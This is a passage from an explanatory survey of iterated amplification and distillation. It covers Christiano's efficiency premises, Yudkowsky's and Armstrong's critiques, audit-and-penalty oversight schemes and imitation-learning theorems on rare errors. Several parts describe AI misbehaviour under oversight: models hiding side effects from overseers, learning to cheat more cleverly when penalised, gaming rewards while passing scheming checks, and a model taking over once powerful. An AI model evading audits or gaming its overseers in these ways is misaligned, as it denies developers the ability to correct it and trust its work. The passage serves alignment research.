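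Christiano later tried to define precisely what it takes to be well enough informed. The definition in *Towards formalizing universality* involves an onlooker, such as the developer, who has to decide whom to trust. Let E be the onlooker's expectations, E1 the overseer's, and E2 the beliefs that one could reasonably attribute to the model. The overseer *dominates* the model if

E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)]

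for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, the onlooker goes on trusting the overseer's estimate after learning anything about what the overseer and the model believe.

The side letter breaks this condition. An onlooker who learns that B_n's expected value for signing is 40 while A_(n+1)'s is −200 should suspect that A_(n+1) has information B_n lacks. If B_n dominated A_(n+1), the onlooker could ignore the disagreement, because B_n's estimate would already reflect any information A_(n+1) had.

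Christiano also considers selection at a higher level, where someone who searches through enough models may find one that happens to fool the overseer. He applies the definition to the whole process, including the search, so the overseer has to understand what the search has learned as well as what the final model believes. This standard is demanding, and it also depends on who is judging, since the overseer has to know every fact that the onlooker knows. Christiano calls the definition preliminary and doubts that any of the practical systems he lists would meet it without additional mechanisms.

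### The argument as numbered premises

Given both efficiency premises, the argument for approval-based distillation is as follows. P(a) is the predicted rating of action a, R(a) is the rating B_n would give it, and U(a) is its true value. I is all the information the choice of action can depend on, including the predictions.

1. A_0 is aligned, because H trained it and was able to judge what it did.
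2. If A_n is aligned, then B_n is aligned too, and is more capable than A_(n+1).
3. A_(n+1) chooses the action with the highest P(a).
4. Predictor efficiency: E[R(a) | I] = P(a) for every action that A_(n+1) could choose.
5. Overseer efficiency: E[U(a) | I] = E[R(a) | I] for the same actions.
6. Premises 3 to 5 stay true when people use the model on questions that its training did not cover.

Conclusion: every model in the chain is aligned.

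If both the predictor and the overseer are efficient, an action's predicted rating equals its expected value given the information I, or E[U(a) | I] = P(a). The action with the highest predicted rating is therefore also the best action given I. So A_(n+1) is aligned whenever B_n is, and the assumption about teams extends the result to the next round. Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky both dispute parts of this argument, Armstrong because he doubts that "aligned" has a meaning separate from capacity.

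Imitation does not search for answers that B_n overrates, so the argument does not need to assume overseer efficiency. Predictor efficiency then has to cover whole answers instead of a single score, and the distillation step depends almost entirely on it.

No real model will satisfy the equations exactly. If every predicted rating is within e points of the action's expected true value, the chosen action can be at most 2e points worse than the best one available. For example, if e is 5, the model may choose an action with a predicted rating of 80 that is worth 75 over one with a predicted rating of 79 that is worth 84. This limit holds only if the error is at most e for every action the model could choose, including strange ones, so an average error of 5 points is not enough.

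The limit also covers only a single round, and ALBA itself warns that errors could grow as they move up the hierarchy.

### Later statements of the assumption

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) says that iterated amplification relies on the "crucial assumption" that errors won't keep accumulating over the rounds, and cites Leike and colleagues for this. Leike and colleagues are more cautious, calling it an important open question whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next, or whether training can dampen them, for instance by using several agents together or teaching agents to look for mistakes. They think an induction could show the whole hierarchy to be aligned only if the accumulation has a limit and each round of training produces an aligned agent.

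Leike and colleagues' method, recursive reward modelling, is a form of iterated amplification in which earlier agents help a person evaluate the next one. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, the person might use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters. They warn that this list has to be complete. If no assistant checks whether the novel copies an existing one, the writing agent may learn that copying carries no penalty. The person's ratings then contain an error that the agent can foresee, so overseer efficiency fails even if every assistant does its job perfectly.

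In 2025 the same induction appeared in arguments about whether current language models are on course to be safe. In the optimistic version, an aligned model N can help align model N+1. The new model is weaker than model N for most of its training, so model N can help give it good values early, and later training only has to preserve them. The base case was Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024.

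This version meets the condition of the oversight lemma for most of training but not at the end, because the finished model N+1 is supposed to be more capable than its overseer. Christiano's scheme tries to avoid this problem by amplifying model N first, so that a large team oversees the new model until training ends. Without amplification, the claim that good values survive the last part of training needs separate support. The induction could also preserve misalignment, since a subtly misaligned model N might pass on its own goals to its successor instead of the developers' goals.

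*Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* calls plans of this kind "alignment bootstrapping" and identifies it as a central feature of both DeepMind's and Anthropic's plans for building superintelligent AI safely. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a plan that begins with AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design evaluations for alignment research. Developers first confirm that these agents are not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. An agent can pass that check and still occasionally game its reward, because isolated misbehaviour does not count as scheming. The base case of such a plan may therefore be an agent that has no hidden goal but sometimes produces research that looks better to its overseers than it is.

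## The dispute over inexact copies

Distillation never produces a perfect copy, so the safety argument depends on what happens when a copy of a trustworthy person or team is slightly wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examined this in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). MIRI published his critique with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs.

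Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a good person is as good as that person. He would give Christiano "the keys to the universe", expecting to get them back, and would trust an exact copy just as much. He would not trust a model trained to maximise Christiano's approval, because it might find ways to win approval that Christiano would regret. But he didn't know how fast the guarantee weakens as the copy becomes less exact. This mattered because he had objected that perfect imitation would take vast resources, and Christiano's replies suggested that the imitation didn't need to be perfect.

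### The X-and-only-X problem

Yudkowsky values exact imitation because it would solve what he calls the X-and-only-X problem. Training can reward a property X that is easy to check, but developers want the output to serve X and nothing else. His example is a program that solves Rubik's cubes. A developer can run the program, confirm that it works and count its moves, so it is easy to train an AI system to write programs that solve the cube in few moves. But the program might also use the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. A program could have countless hidden behaviors like this, and no simple scoring rule can check that it has none of them.

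An exact imitation of a human programmer avoids the problem because its programs have only the properties that the programmer's would have. If the programmer doesn't hide transmitters in puzzle solvers, the imitation won't either.

Christiano agreed, but he thought perfect imitation implausible and wasn't counting on it. In his plan, an overseer that could see the model's reasoning would catch any action chosen for a harmful side effect. Developers would also look for situations where the model was especially likely to behave badly, or for proof that it would not. He considered both problems hard, and wrote that if either turned out to be impossible he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

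His plan therefore depends heavily on overseer efficiency. If the model can hide something from B_n in a program, it can predict an error in B_n's rating.

### Three kinds of inexact copy

Yudkowsky thinks the protection left in an imperfect copy depends on how it differs from the original. If the copy's outputs are close to the original's by some numerical measure, he expects the guarantee to disappear very quickly when something intelligent can choose where the differences fall. A 2,000-word memo that differs from H's by one word is 99.95% the same, but if that word is "capped" where H wrote "uncapped", the client may sign a contract that H would have rejected.

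He is much less worried about a copy that behaves exactly like Christiano but is five IQ points less intelligent. If that is the only difference, and developers know it is, the copy would be very unlikely to hide a transmitter in a puzzle solver. Such a copy can be safe without being efficient. H may know that it tends to overlook promises in a contract's schedules, and so can foresee its errors. The copy isn't using those errors to achieve anything, although a supplier who learned about them could exploit them.

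People can't tell the last kind of copy apart from the original. Yudkowsky thinks the guarantee is then completely lost, because the copy could do any harm that a person can't detect. This case bears most directly on predictor efficiency. A person who can't distinguish the copy's answers from the real ones can't foresee its errors either, so the copy is efficient relative to that person. Yudkowsky objects that such a tester is too weak. Christiano's plan needs B_n to judge the copy instead.

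Yudkowsky argues that developers can't avoid these distinctions by training until the copy is exact, because exact imitation takes more ability than outperforming the original. For example, building a Go program that could beat the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is easier than building one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from his. Similarly, people are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pen and paper. One commenter on the critique explained that there are many ways to match someone's skill but very few to be indistinguishable from them. Yudkowsky concludes that a machine able to pass as human under the strictest examination would probably be smarter than anyone on Earth. Christiano agreed with this too, and gave it as a reason why other solutions are needed.

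### Less competent but harmless

Christiano expected his imperfect imitations to "mess up all over the place", and he wanted to arrange the system so that "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment". He believes misalignment comes from *optimisation pressure*, meaning that something in the system is searching for results its operators don't want. A model that sometimes misreads clause 14 will cost the client money, but one that chooses whichever reading is most likely to win H's approval is more dangerous. Christiano therefore wanted to start with weak models that do no harmful searching, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat.

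Another commenter supported part of this view by distinguishing harmful plans disguised as good ones from imperfections that are merely hard to detect. If the person being copied would never disguise a harmful plan, a copy would have to be grossly inaccurate to produce one. Small errors might make the copy worse at its job without giving it a plan of its own.

A harsher critic replied that of course there is pressure towards misalignment, since even ordinary people often fail to act in the interests of those they work for. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove this pressure and had not claimed to have done so. He listed several sources of it that worried him, including ideas that spread through a large team because they are good at spreading, and occasional harmful scheming by the people being copied.

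Yudkowsky developed his objection in a later discussion. He expects a trained model to mostly do what its training rewarded but to have "weird squiggles", odd errors that appear only on special inputs. Researchers already knew of such errors in image classifiers, which can misidentify a picture after tiny changes. He doubts that any practical amount of computing power would remove the squiggles, and expects a capable system to run into them because its search for good results produces unusual inputs. In the previous section's example, choosing the highest-rated of a hundred memos had the same effect.

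Christiano replied that developers can train on the unusual inputs too, since the system generates them. People could correct most of the remaining errors, so those would be tolerable. The model would only need to avoid failures that nobody could recover from, and it could leave a very wide margin around those. He thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment methods, once they worked, would keep working as AI systems grew, and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that they would not.

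Christiano's reply weakens the premise for most answers and strengthens it for a few. A model that follows his plan can misjudge thousands of ordinary contracts, even in ways that H can foresee. But it must be right every time about which actions are catastrophic, and a low average error is poor evidence of that. Those actions may also be hard to separate from the rest of the work. One participant in the discussion pointed out that if an AI system helps prevent a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of nearly every decision it makes. Voting among copies could correct occasional independent mistakes, but probably not a mistake that all the copies make.

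### Copies of systems made of copies

Later models in a chain also have to copy earlier copies. Yudkowsky uses D for the degree of imperfection that a scheme allows, and calls a copy of a person a *D-imitation* if the copy has that much imperfection. A *DD-imitation* is an equally imperfect copy of a team made of D-imitations. If A_1 imitates H, then A_2, which imitates B_1, is a DD-imitation.

He said that he would begin to take a practical interest in the method if he believed all of the following:

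- Developers can build AI systems able to learn both kinds of imitation before some other, unaligned AI ends the world.
- Both kinds reliably keep the goodness of the people they imitate, despite their imperfections.
- Teams of D-imitations are capable enough for a *pivotal act*, one that decisively reduces the danger from other AI systems. The good intentions of the members must also govern what the team does, and this must still be true of DD-imitations.
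- Developers can either trust one powerful AI system to imitate faithfully or get faithful imitation from many systems they don't trust, using few human examples and perhaps 20 times the computing power, but not a million times.

The second condition is the closest to predictor efficiency. The copy that people can't tell from the original shows that efficiency alone would not satisfy this condition. Efficiency would not be strictly necessary either, because the slightly less intelligent copy of Christiano makes foreseeable mistakes but remains good.

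The third condition concerns amplification. Yudkowsky compares the team to a bureaucracy whose members each work for a day and never see the whole picture. Good people could carry out the individual steps of a program that none of them understands, and their goodness would not affect what the program does, so B_n could be harmful even if every copy were exact.

They disagreed less about overhead. Yudkowsky estimated that removing untrustworthy predictors could take about 14 million samples of a person's work, while Christiano guessed that a small fixed number for each bad predictor would be enough. Christiano agreed that no project could survive being a million times slower than its competitors, and thought even ten times slower would almost certainly be too slow.

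### Small losses over a hundred rounds

Zhu (2018) stated the worry about copies of copies most simply, in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*. Alex Zhu had discussed the proposal with Christiano at length, and Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views. Zhu's imagined sceptic says that imitation loses many small details. The sceptic might accept that loss after one round, but would not feel good about the model's alignment after 100.

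Zhu agrees, and answers that imitation mainly gets each new model started. Most of the guarantee comes from approval training, in which B_n rewards the model for good work and for answering questions about its reasoning, and punishes it for subversive thoughts. Developers also train the model for robustness, for example by having a red team construct situations that tempt it to misbehave. On this account, A_100 is not only a copy of earlier models, because it has also had to satisfy an overseer itself.

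The answer would remove the problem if the whole overseer stayed the same, but only H does. Zhu says that H's assistants, which are copies of the previous model, do most of the inspecting. An error can therefore be passed on through the judging even when no model imitates another. If A_40 stops noticing a certain kind of deception, B_40 may not punish it in A_41, and A_41 will then help to judge A_42.

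Thorough inspection also takes too many resources to do often, so Zhu proposes that B_n audit a random sample of the model's work in depth and impose a severe penalty if it finds subversion. Suppose B_n audits one answer in 1,000, and an audit catches 90% of attempts at a certain trick. Each attempt then has a 0.09% chance of being punished, so the penalty must be about 1,100 times the gain to deter the model. If audits never catch the trick, no penalty is large enough. The scheme therefore still assumes overseer efficiency, at least for serious deception.

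Approval training also needs accurate prediction. If the model tries the trick once in a million answers, an audit will coincide with an attempt about once in a billion answers. Training will rarely punish the trick directly, so the model has to infer from other cases that B_n would object. That inference is a prediction of B_n's judgement, and predictor efficiency rules out errors of this kind. Approval training therefore relies on predictor efficiency in addition to the premise about the overseer.

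Christiano hoped that robustness training could catch what random audits miss. B_n would search repeatedly for an input on which A_(n+1) behaves harmfully. If B_n does this badly 10% of the time, a tenth of the searches are wasted, but that doesn't mean the model is harmful on a tenth of all inputs. A commenter objected that B_n might do well at this task for nearly every model except the one it has to check. Christiano replied that B_n would keep being given the task with the current model and trained on the results. Repetition works well when each search has an independent chance of success, but if every copy of A_n has the same blind spot, a thousand searches may find no more than a single search would.

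Zhu raises a similar worry about delegation. If H asks an assistant to check that all is well, and that assistant asks another, the last of 100 assistants may have a very distorted idea of what H wants. Zhu again accepts the point and says the chain should preserve *corrigibility*, a willingness to be corrected. A corrigible model asks its overseer whenever it is unsure what the overseer would approve of. Christiano's intuition is that corrigibility is simple enough to learn and tends to strengthen itself, because a model that tries to avoid being unhelpful will look for its own faults.

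If that is right, small losses would shrink over the rounds instead of growing. But asking when unsure only helps with errors the model suspects. A model that is confident clause 14 covers the schedules will not ask about it. Yudkowsky also doubts that deference survives an increase in intelligence, and compares it to a belief that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) persisting in a mind that otherwise reasons well. Zhu reports that Christiano would be much more pessimistic about the whole plan if corrigibility turned out to be unlearnable or fragile.

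### Armstrong's dilemma

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, argued that the chain could fail even if every copy was exact. His post, also called *ALBA*, begins with a reward that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people think to test. H trains the first model on this reward, and each later system passes it on without error. Eventually one model is powerful enough to take over. It pushes the world into untested circumstances and keeps maximising the same reward, probably with disastrous results.

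The model in this story became dangerous because its power grew, without any change in goals, so Armstrong doubts that "aligned" means anything apart from a given level of capability. A commenter gave the example of an AI system that doesn't care how much energy it uses. It starts at 1 watt and uses ten times as much after each improvement, so a test in the early rounds would find nothing wrong. After ten improvements it uses 10 gigawatts, and after nineteen it needs 10 billion gigawatts.

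Predictor efficiency can't prevent this failure. A_(n+1) could predict B_n's judgements perfectly and still learn a reward that is wrong in situations neither of them has considered. The problem is with overseer efficiency and the assumption that both forms of efficiency extend to new situations.

Armstrong discussed the problem with Christiano, who confirmed that by "aligned" he meant more than well behaved. An aligned model takes no unaligned actions and also judges its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's ability to do the same for the next model. Armstrong accepted that an induction can preserve this property, but found it much less intuitive than niceness. It requires H to make sure that A_0 will judge A_1 well, that A_1 will then judge A_2 well, and so on up to models far beyond H's understanding.

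He expected any definition of alignment to lead to one of four results. It might fail to pass from one model to the next. It might pass, but only because it already contains everything that people value, in which case the induction achieves nothing. It might pass but be too narrow to make a powerful system safe. Or it might work, but need only one or two rounds. He thought the last result was the least likely.

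One reply accepted the dilemma for models that each maximise a simple measure of value, but said early models need not do this. An early model could try to help people, recognise that it doesn't know how, and ask them. It could continue this way for many rounds before it learned enough about human values to act on them alone. The induction would then be useful even without starting from a complete account of what is good. This seems the best way out of the dilemma, but it relies on models staying corrigible as they become more capable. Another commenter worried that even a 99.9% chance of preserving corrigibility in each round would not be enough over many rounds.

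### Whether the first model is already dangerous

Yudkowsky's most sweeping objection is that developers could not safely start the process. Suppose they want to imitate people with an IQ of 90 who think for one day, accurately enough that the copies stay sensible and well-meaning inside a huge bureaucracy. He thinks an AI system able to learn this would have to be powerful enough to deceive its makers, so they would already need the kind of aligned, very powerful system that the process is meant to produce. He expected the method to fail if developers used weak AI and to kill them if they used a superintelligence.

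He and Christiano had argued about this on Facebook in 2017. Christiano agreed that a large enough learned system would be fatal to people who faced it unaided. But he argued that developers would build an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before they tried to build one with an IQ of 200, because training by small adjustments makes intelligence rise almost continuously. The smartest aligned system would therefore never be far behind the one in training. Christiano's first model would be below human level and similar to the AI of the time.

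Buck Shlegeris, who worked with Christiano on the 2018 experiments, suggested Yudkowsky might answer that getting an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 is itself unlikely, and that a system too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to help much with amplification. Christiano replied that anyone who believed this should say exactly what current systems could not do. Language models have since given Christiano's view some support. Early ones learned to imitate human writing and were useful assistants long before they could threaten anyone. But they were never the faithful imitations of particular people that Yudkowsky had in mind, and they do not test the later rounds.

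Christiano has become less confident in the proposal. He later recalled that until mid-2017 he thought something like it could plausibly work without too many big changes. He was still relatively optimistic in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. A reader who had noticed his work on a different approach in 2021 asked, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* Christiano called it a plausible way to train superhuman systems, but said it was not fully worked out and its versions were each unsatisfactory in some way. He preferred to describe it as a research direction.

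Christiano now leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use a model's internal structure to estimate how likely it is to fail catastrophically, and then train the model to lower that estimate. This could in principle reveal a failure too rare to appear in a sample of answers. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, from October 2026, he put ARC's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. He also expected people would soon have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems, as they would in iterated amplification.

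In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that nobody had yet shown that less capable models can effectively supervise more capable ones, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. Amplification is meant to avoid the need for such supervision. The same lectures, which appear in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe a more serious problem for the plan to audit and punish, which is that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

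## Theorems on a single distillation step

Christiano answered Yudkowsky that a copy can make many ordinary mistakes as long as it never makes a catastrophic one. Whether training can produce such a copy is partly a mathematical question in the theory of *imitation learning*, in which a model learns to act by copying an expert. In distillation, the expert is the amplified overseer, B_n, and the learner is the distilled model, A_(n+1).

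### What a small distance leaves open

A training loss is an average over examples, and a low average permits some surprising behaviour. The simplest way to see this is through *total variation distance*, which measures how far apart two random behaviours are. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, define it as

D_TV(P, Q) = max over S of |P(S) − Q(S)| = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|,

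where P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities that the overseer and the copy take action a, and S is any set of actions. The distance is the largest gap between the two in the probability of any event. If B_n recommends signing a contract 60% of the time, the copy does so 55% of the time, and both otherwise recommend refusing, the distance is 0.05.

Suppose the copy is at distance η from B_n, and S consists of something B_n never does, such as sending the client's money to a stranger. Then P(S) is 0, so Q(S) can be anything up to η. If η is one in a million and the copy makes a million decisions a day, it may send money to a stranger about once a day. A copy that instead misspells a client's name once in a million decisions, which B_n also never does, is at the same distance from B_n.

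The training loss doesn't distinguish these copies either. Language models usually learn by minimising *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's actual output. If a copy shifts a share η of its probability from things B_n does to something B_n never does, its average loss rises by −ln(1 − η), which is about η for small η. A rise of 0.000001 would be too small to detect in the ordinary noise of a measured loss.

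The average also runs over inputs. An average distance of one in a million could mean that the copy is slightly unreliable everywhere, or that it is always wrong on one input in a million, like the scoring model that a single twelve-word sentence could fool. A low loss therefore doesn't establish predictor efficiency.

### Errors that build up within a task

Many tasks have steps that depend on earlier ones. Suppose A_(n+1) reviews a contract in 100 steps, writing a note after each step and relying on its earlier notes. Its training records contain only B_n's notes. If A_(n+1) wrongly writes at step 12 that the liability cap covers data breaches, it starts step 13 from a note unlike any it saw in training, and may make further mistakes.

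Suppose a model errs with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert encounters. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that such a model, acting on its own for T steps, can make as many as εT² mistakes on average, according to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 0.001 × 100² = 10 mistakes. If mistakes never led to others, the average would be 0.1.

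The square arises because a mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil all the steps after it. In the example, the model has a 0.001 probability of making a mistake at each of 100 steps, and on average about 50 steps remain after a mistake. A model that never recovers from its first mistake therefore gets about 5 steps wrong, which is half the bound.

The same paper introduced a remedy called DAgger. The model does the task itself, and the expert marks what the expert would have done in each situation the model reached. Developers add these corrections to the training data, retrain the model and repeat. The training data then include examples of what to do after a wrong note, and the model's expected number of mistakes grows only in proportion to εT, or about 0.1 in the example.

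This improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure this with a number μ, the most loss that one wrong step can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When a mistake is easy to correct, such as a wrong note that the model can cross out, μ is about the loss of one step and DAgger's bound is of order εT. But when one wrong step can ruin the whole task, such as the client signing a contract that can't be undone, μ can be as large as T and the bound returns to εT². DAgger's advantage is therefore smallest for irreversible acts, which are the most important to prevent in Christiano's plan.

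### Why longer tasks need not be harder to copy

Foster and colleagues also showed that plain imitation is better than the older analysis suggested. They consider the probability ρ that the model departs from the expert at least once during a task. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, ρ is the same whether the model or the expert is doing the task, because both face the same situations until the first departure. If total rewards range from 0 to R, the model's expected loss relative to the expert is at most R × ρ.

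Training with log loss on n complete tasks reduces ρ at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of steps. With N candidate models and a probability p that the guarantee fails, the model's expected loss is at most

8R × ln(2N/p) / n.

The earlier calculation still holds for a given ε. A model with ε = 0.001 departs from the expert in about 9.5% of 100-step tasks. If only the final verdict counts and is worth 1, the model loses at most 0.095. If each step is worth 1, the model could lose 9.5. The new result is that log loss on complete tasks makes ε shrink as tasks get longer, which cancels one factor of T.

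The guarantee requires one of the N candidates to match the expert exactly, a condition called *realizability*. The model must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, or N will grow with T. New tasks must also come from the same source as the training tasks, which rules out a supplier who designs contracts to fool the model. If the expert sometimes acts randomly, as people do, the guaranteed error can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, so halving it can take four times as many records. Without further assumptions, no method, including DAgger, can improve on plain imitation across all such problems. In Foster and colleagues' experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the loss.

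The guarantee is also much too weak to rule out rare disasters. A model that takes a million bits to specify is one of 2^1,000,000 candidates, so ln N is about 693,000. With R = 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 takes about 550 million records, and guaranteeing a loss of at most one in a million takes about 5.5 trillion. Networks usually learn from far fewer records than these worst-case counts, but confidence in a network trained on fewer records comes from experience rather than from the theorem.

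This argument depends heavily on the model matching the expert exactly. A model can't exactly reproduce a continuous action such as a steering angle, as it can a choice of word, so it departs from the expert almost immediately. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves, if the expert and the copy both respond smoothly and without randomness.

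The proof uses two systems with two different experts. Each expert's behaviour would destabilise the other system, and the data are too limited to show which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would keep either system stable, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. In simulations of a system built this way, a plain copy of the expert eventually did worse than random steering. Models that choose several actions at a time avoided much of the damage, as did diffusion models, which can produce more varied actions. Sufficiently spread-out training data also help. The result matters most for robots, since language models choose from a finite list of words.

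### Training on the model's own work

The closest thing to DAgger for language models is *on-policy distillation*. *Learning from Evolving Errors* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a process in which the model writes a response and, at each point in that response, a stronger teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). The teacher can also be the same model, given the solution. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) treats the central issue as when the teacher's guidance stays reliable and learnable as the student changes.

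Many versions minimise *reverse KL divergence*, the average over the student's own outputs of ln(student's probability / teacher's probability). This measure is infinite if the student gives any probability to something the teacher would never do. But training checks only a random sample of the student's outputs, so it will probably miss an act that the student tries very rarely, and the infinite penalty may not provide the protection Christiano needs.

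Zhang and colleagues tested whether on-policy training helps when the student can represent its teacher. They made each teacher by further training the student's starting model. On arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, plain imitation matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. This agrees with the theorem on log loss.

On-policy training can help a lot when the teacher makes mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how a learner can match a clean expert when it only sees a noisy one. If the expert errs on a share q of its steps, a record of T steps is free of errors with probability (1 − q)^T. For 100 steps, this is 37% when q is 1%, but about one in five billion when q is 20%. They prove that learning from the noisy expert's records can require a number of samples proportional to 1/(1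 − q)^T. If the learner can query each step of its own work, the number of samples needed grows no faster than T², at least when the learner knows how the noise behaves.

B_n is a noisy expert too, because it inherits mistakes from A_n. But the theorem assumes the overseer is usually right in every situation, so it doesn't cover a blind spot that all the copies of A_n share.

Papers also disagree about why on-policy training fails on long tasks. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) describes a vicious cycle in which the student's text drifts until it is unfamiliar to the teacher, the teacher's scores become uninformative, and the later parts of the response stop improving. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) finds this explanation incomplete. In its experiments, the teacher took over late in tasks, at the points where the untrained student disagreed with it most. The teacher could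 still finish the task, and did better than the student in every environment. An overseer may therefore be able to rescue a piece of work and still give poor guidance when it only scores the work one token at a time.

*ErrOPD* (2026) examines when a student picks up its teacher's errors. In on-policy training, the update towards an action is proportional to the probability that the student already gives it, so the student learns rare actions slowly. This slows the spread of an overseer's unusual mistakes, but it would equally slow the learning of an unusual but important correction, such as checking the schedules. Tests that use only the student's most likely answer can miss errors it has picked up, because those errors may appear only when it samples from its full range of answers.

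### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved a theorem that directly addresses rare disasters. Their learner can ask the expert to act in its place at any time. It keeps a list of candidate models of the expert, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the expert act. At each step it considers only the top candidates. A candidate is included if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all candidates ranked above it.

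The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any top candidate gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the learner asks the expert with the remaining probability. Suppose one top candidate gives "sign" 70% and "refuse" 30%, while another gives them 90% and 10%. The learner signs with probability 70%, refuses with probability 10% and asks with probability 20%.

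If the true model of the expert is among the top candidates, the learner is never more likely than the expert to choose a given action. So an action that the expert would never take gets a probability of zero, which a bound on total variation distance does not guarantee.

The main assumption is again realizability, meaning that the true model is on the list with some prior weight w. In addition, α must be well below w. The true model then stays among the top candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The results on bad events also require that the world respond to an action the same way whether the learner or the expert chose it. Unlike the earlier theorems, this theorem doesn't need tasks to repeat or new situations to resemble old ones, so it could cover a supplier who changes tactics.

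If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

expected value of Σ θ_t³ ≤ s, where s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because the sum is finite, the learner asks less and less often, although it may never stop completely. Now let p be the probability that some bad event would happen within t steps if the expert did everything. The probability that it happens under the learner, while the true model remains among the top candidates, is at most

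t²s / (ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)))³, where x = t²s / (27p).

This limit approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. Suppose there are two actions, the true model starts with half the weight, and α is 0.05, so that s is 960,000. Over 100 steps, the limit drops below 1 only when p is below about 10^−923. In practice, the guarantee is useful mainly for things the expert would never do at all. The true model in this example also has up to a 10% chance of dropping off the list of top candidates. Making α ten times smaller would cut that to 1% but make s a thousand times larger.

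The method can perform much better than its bounds guarantee. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, with 531,441 candidate models of the agent. Over 20 runs, the learner requested help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. If all the candidates began with equal weight, the theorem's limit s would be about 2 × 10^50.

In the discussion of michaelcohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Christiano raised the concern that the learner might have to ask an unmanageable number of questions. Suppose there are N candidates, of which one is right and each of the others goes wrong at a different moment. Each question might then eliminate only one bad candidate, so the learner could need about N questions. Cohen accepted that his bound was no better than this, but argued that most wrong candidates would fail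 early on ordinary predictions.

Christiano was less optimistic. If models take a trillion bits to specify, it wouldn't surprise him if the right one took 100 bits more than a harmful one, which would make its prior weight 2^100 times smaller. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule that needs fewer questions, and Christiano agreed that it solved the problem for people whose behaviour isn't random. But the number of questions it needs still depends on how much more prior weight the harmful candidates have than the right one. He also pointed out that training a neural network is more like finding one good candidate than keeping a weighted list of them. An ordinary distilled model doesn't get the rule's protection because there are no other candidates to compare it with.

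### How many samples expose a rare fake

Yudkowsky's estimate of 14 million samples, in the critique MIRI published, comes from a similar problem. He imagines a team of people that sends a quadrillion messages and a dishonest predictor that tries to corrupt the team. For each of a billion of those messages, the predictor assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a fake of its choice, so about a thousand fakes will get through.

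The predictor gives the fakes a total probability of one in a million, so it must reduce the probability of each message the person might really write by one millionth of its value. Each real message therefore multiplies the predictor's odds against an honest predictor by 0.999999. After a million samples, the odds fall by a factor of e, about 2.7. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against it takes about 7 million samples, because e^7 is roughly 1,100.

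With a million dishonest predictors, some could gain an advantage of 1,000 to 1 by making lucky bets on other messages. Beating those predictors takes another 7 million samples. Each sample is a day of one person's work, so the total is about 38,000 years of work. Yudkowsky suspected that developers might have to collect this many samples again for every bad predictor.

Christiano had guessed that a small fixed number per bad predictor would be enough. He called the problem tricky but not very worrying, and gave no method. The rule from Cohen and colleagues suggests how a method might work. Suppose the top candidates include an honest predictor, which gives the fake no probability. The lowest probability for the fake is then zero, so the system never sends it and is safe without finding out which predictor is dishonest. The lowest probabilities for real messages add up to 0.999999, so the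 system asks the person only once in a million messages.

But this only shifts the difficulty, because developers then have to run all the predictors and be sure that at least one is honest. Running a million predictors for every message would take too much computation, and Christiano doubted that even a million would be enough. By then he had become more hopeful about checking models and making their reasoning visible.

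### When the model cannot represent its overseer

Distillation often breaks the realizability assumption by design, because the new model has to do in a second what takes B_n an hour. In the earlier example, the overseer that factors a 200-digit number might list the two primes in its report. A fast model that imitates the report can't find them, so it writes two plausible numbers instead. Anyone can predict that their product will be wrong, and check by multiplying them. The honest output, "I don't know", would be better, but imitation penalises it because it never appears in B_n's reports.

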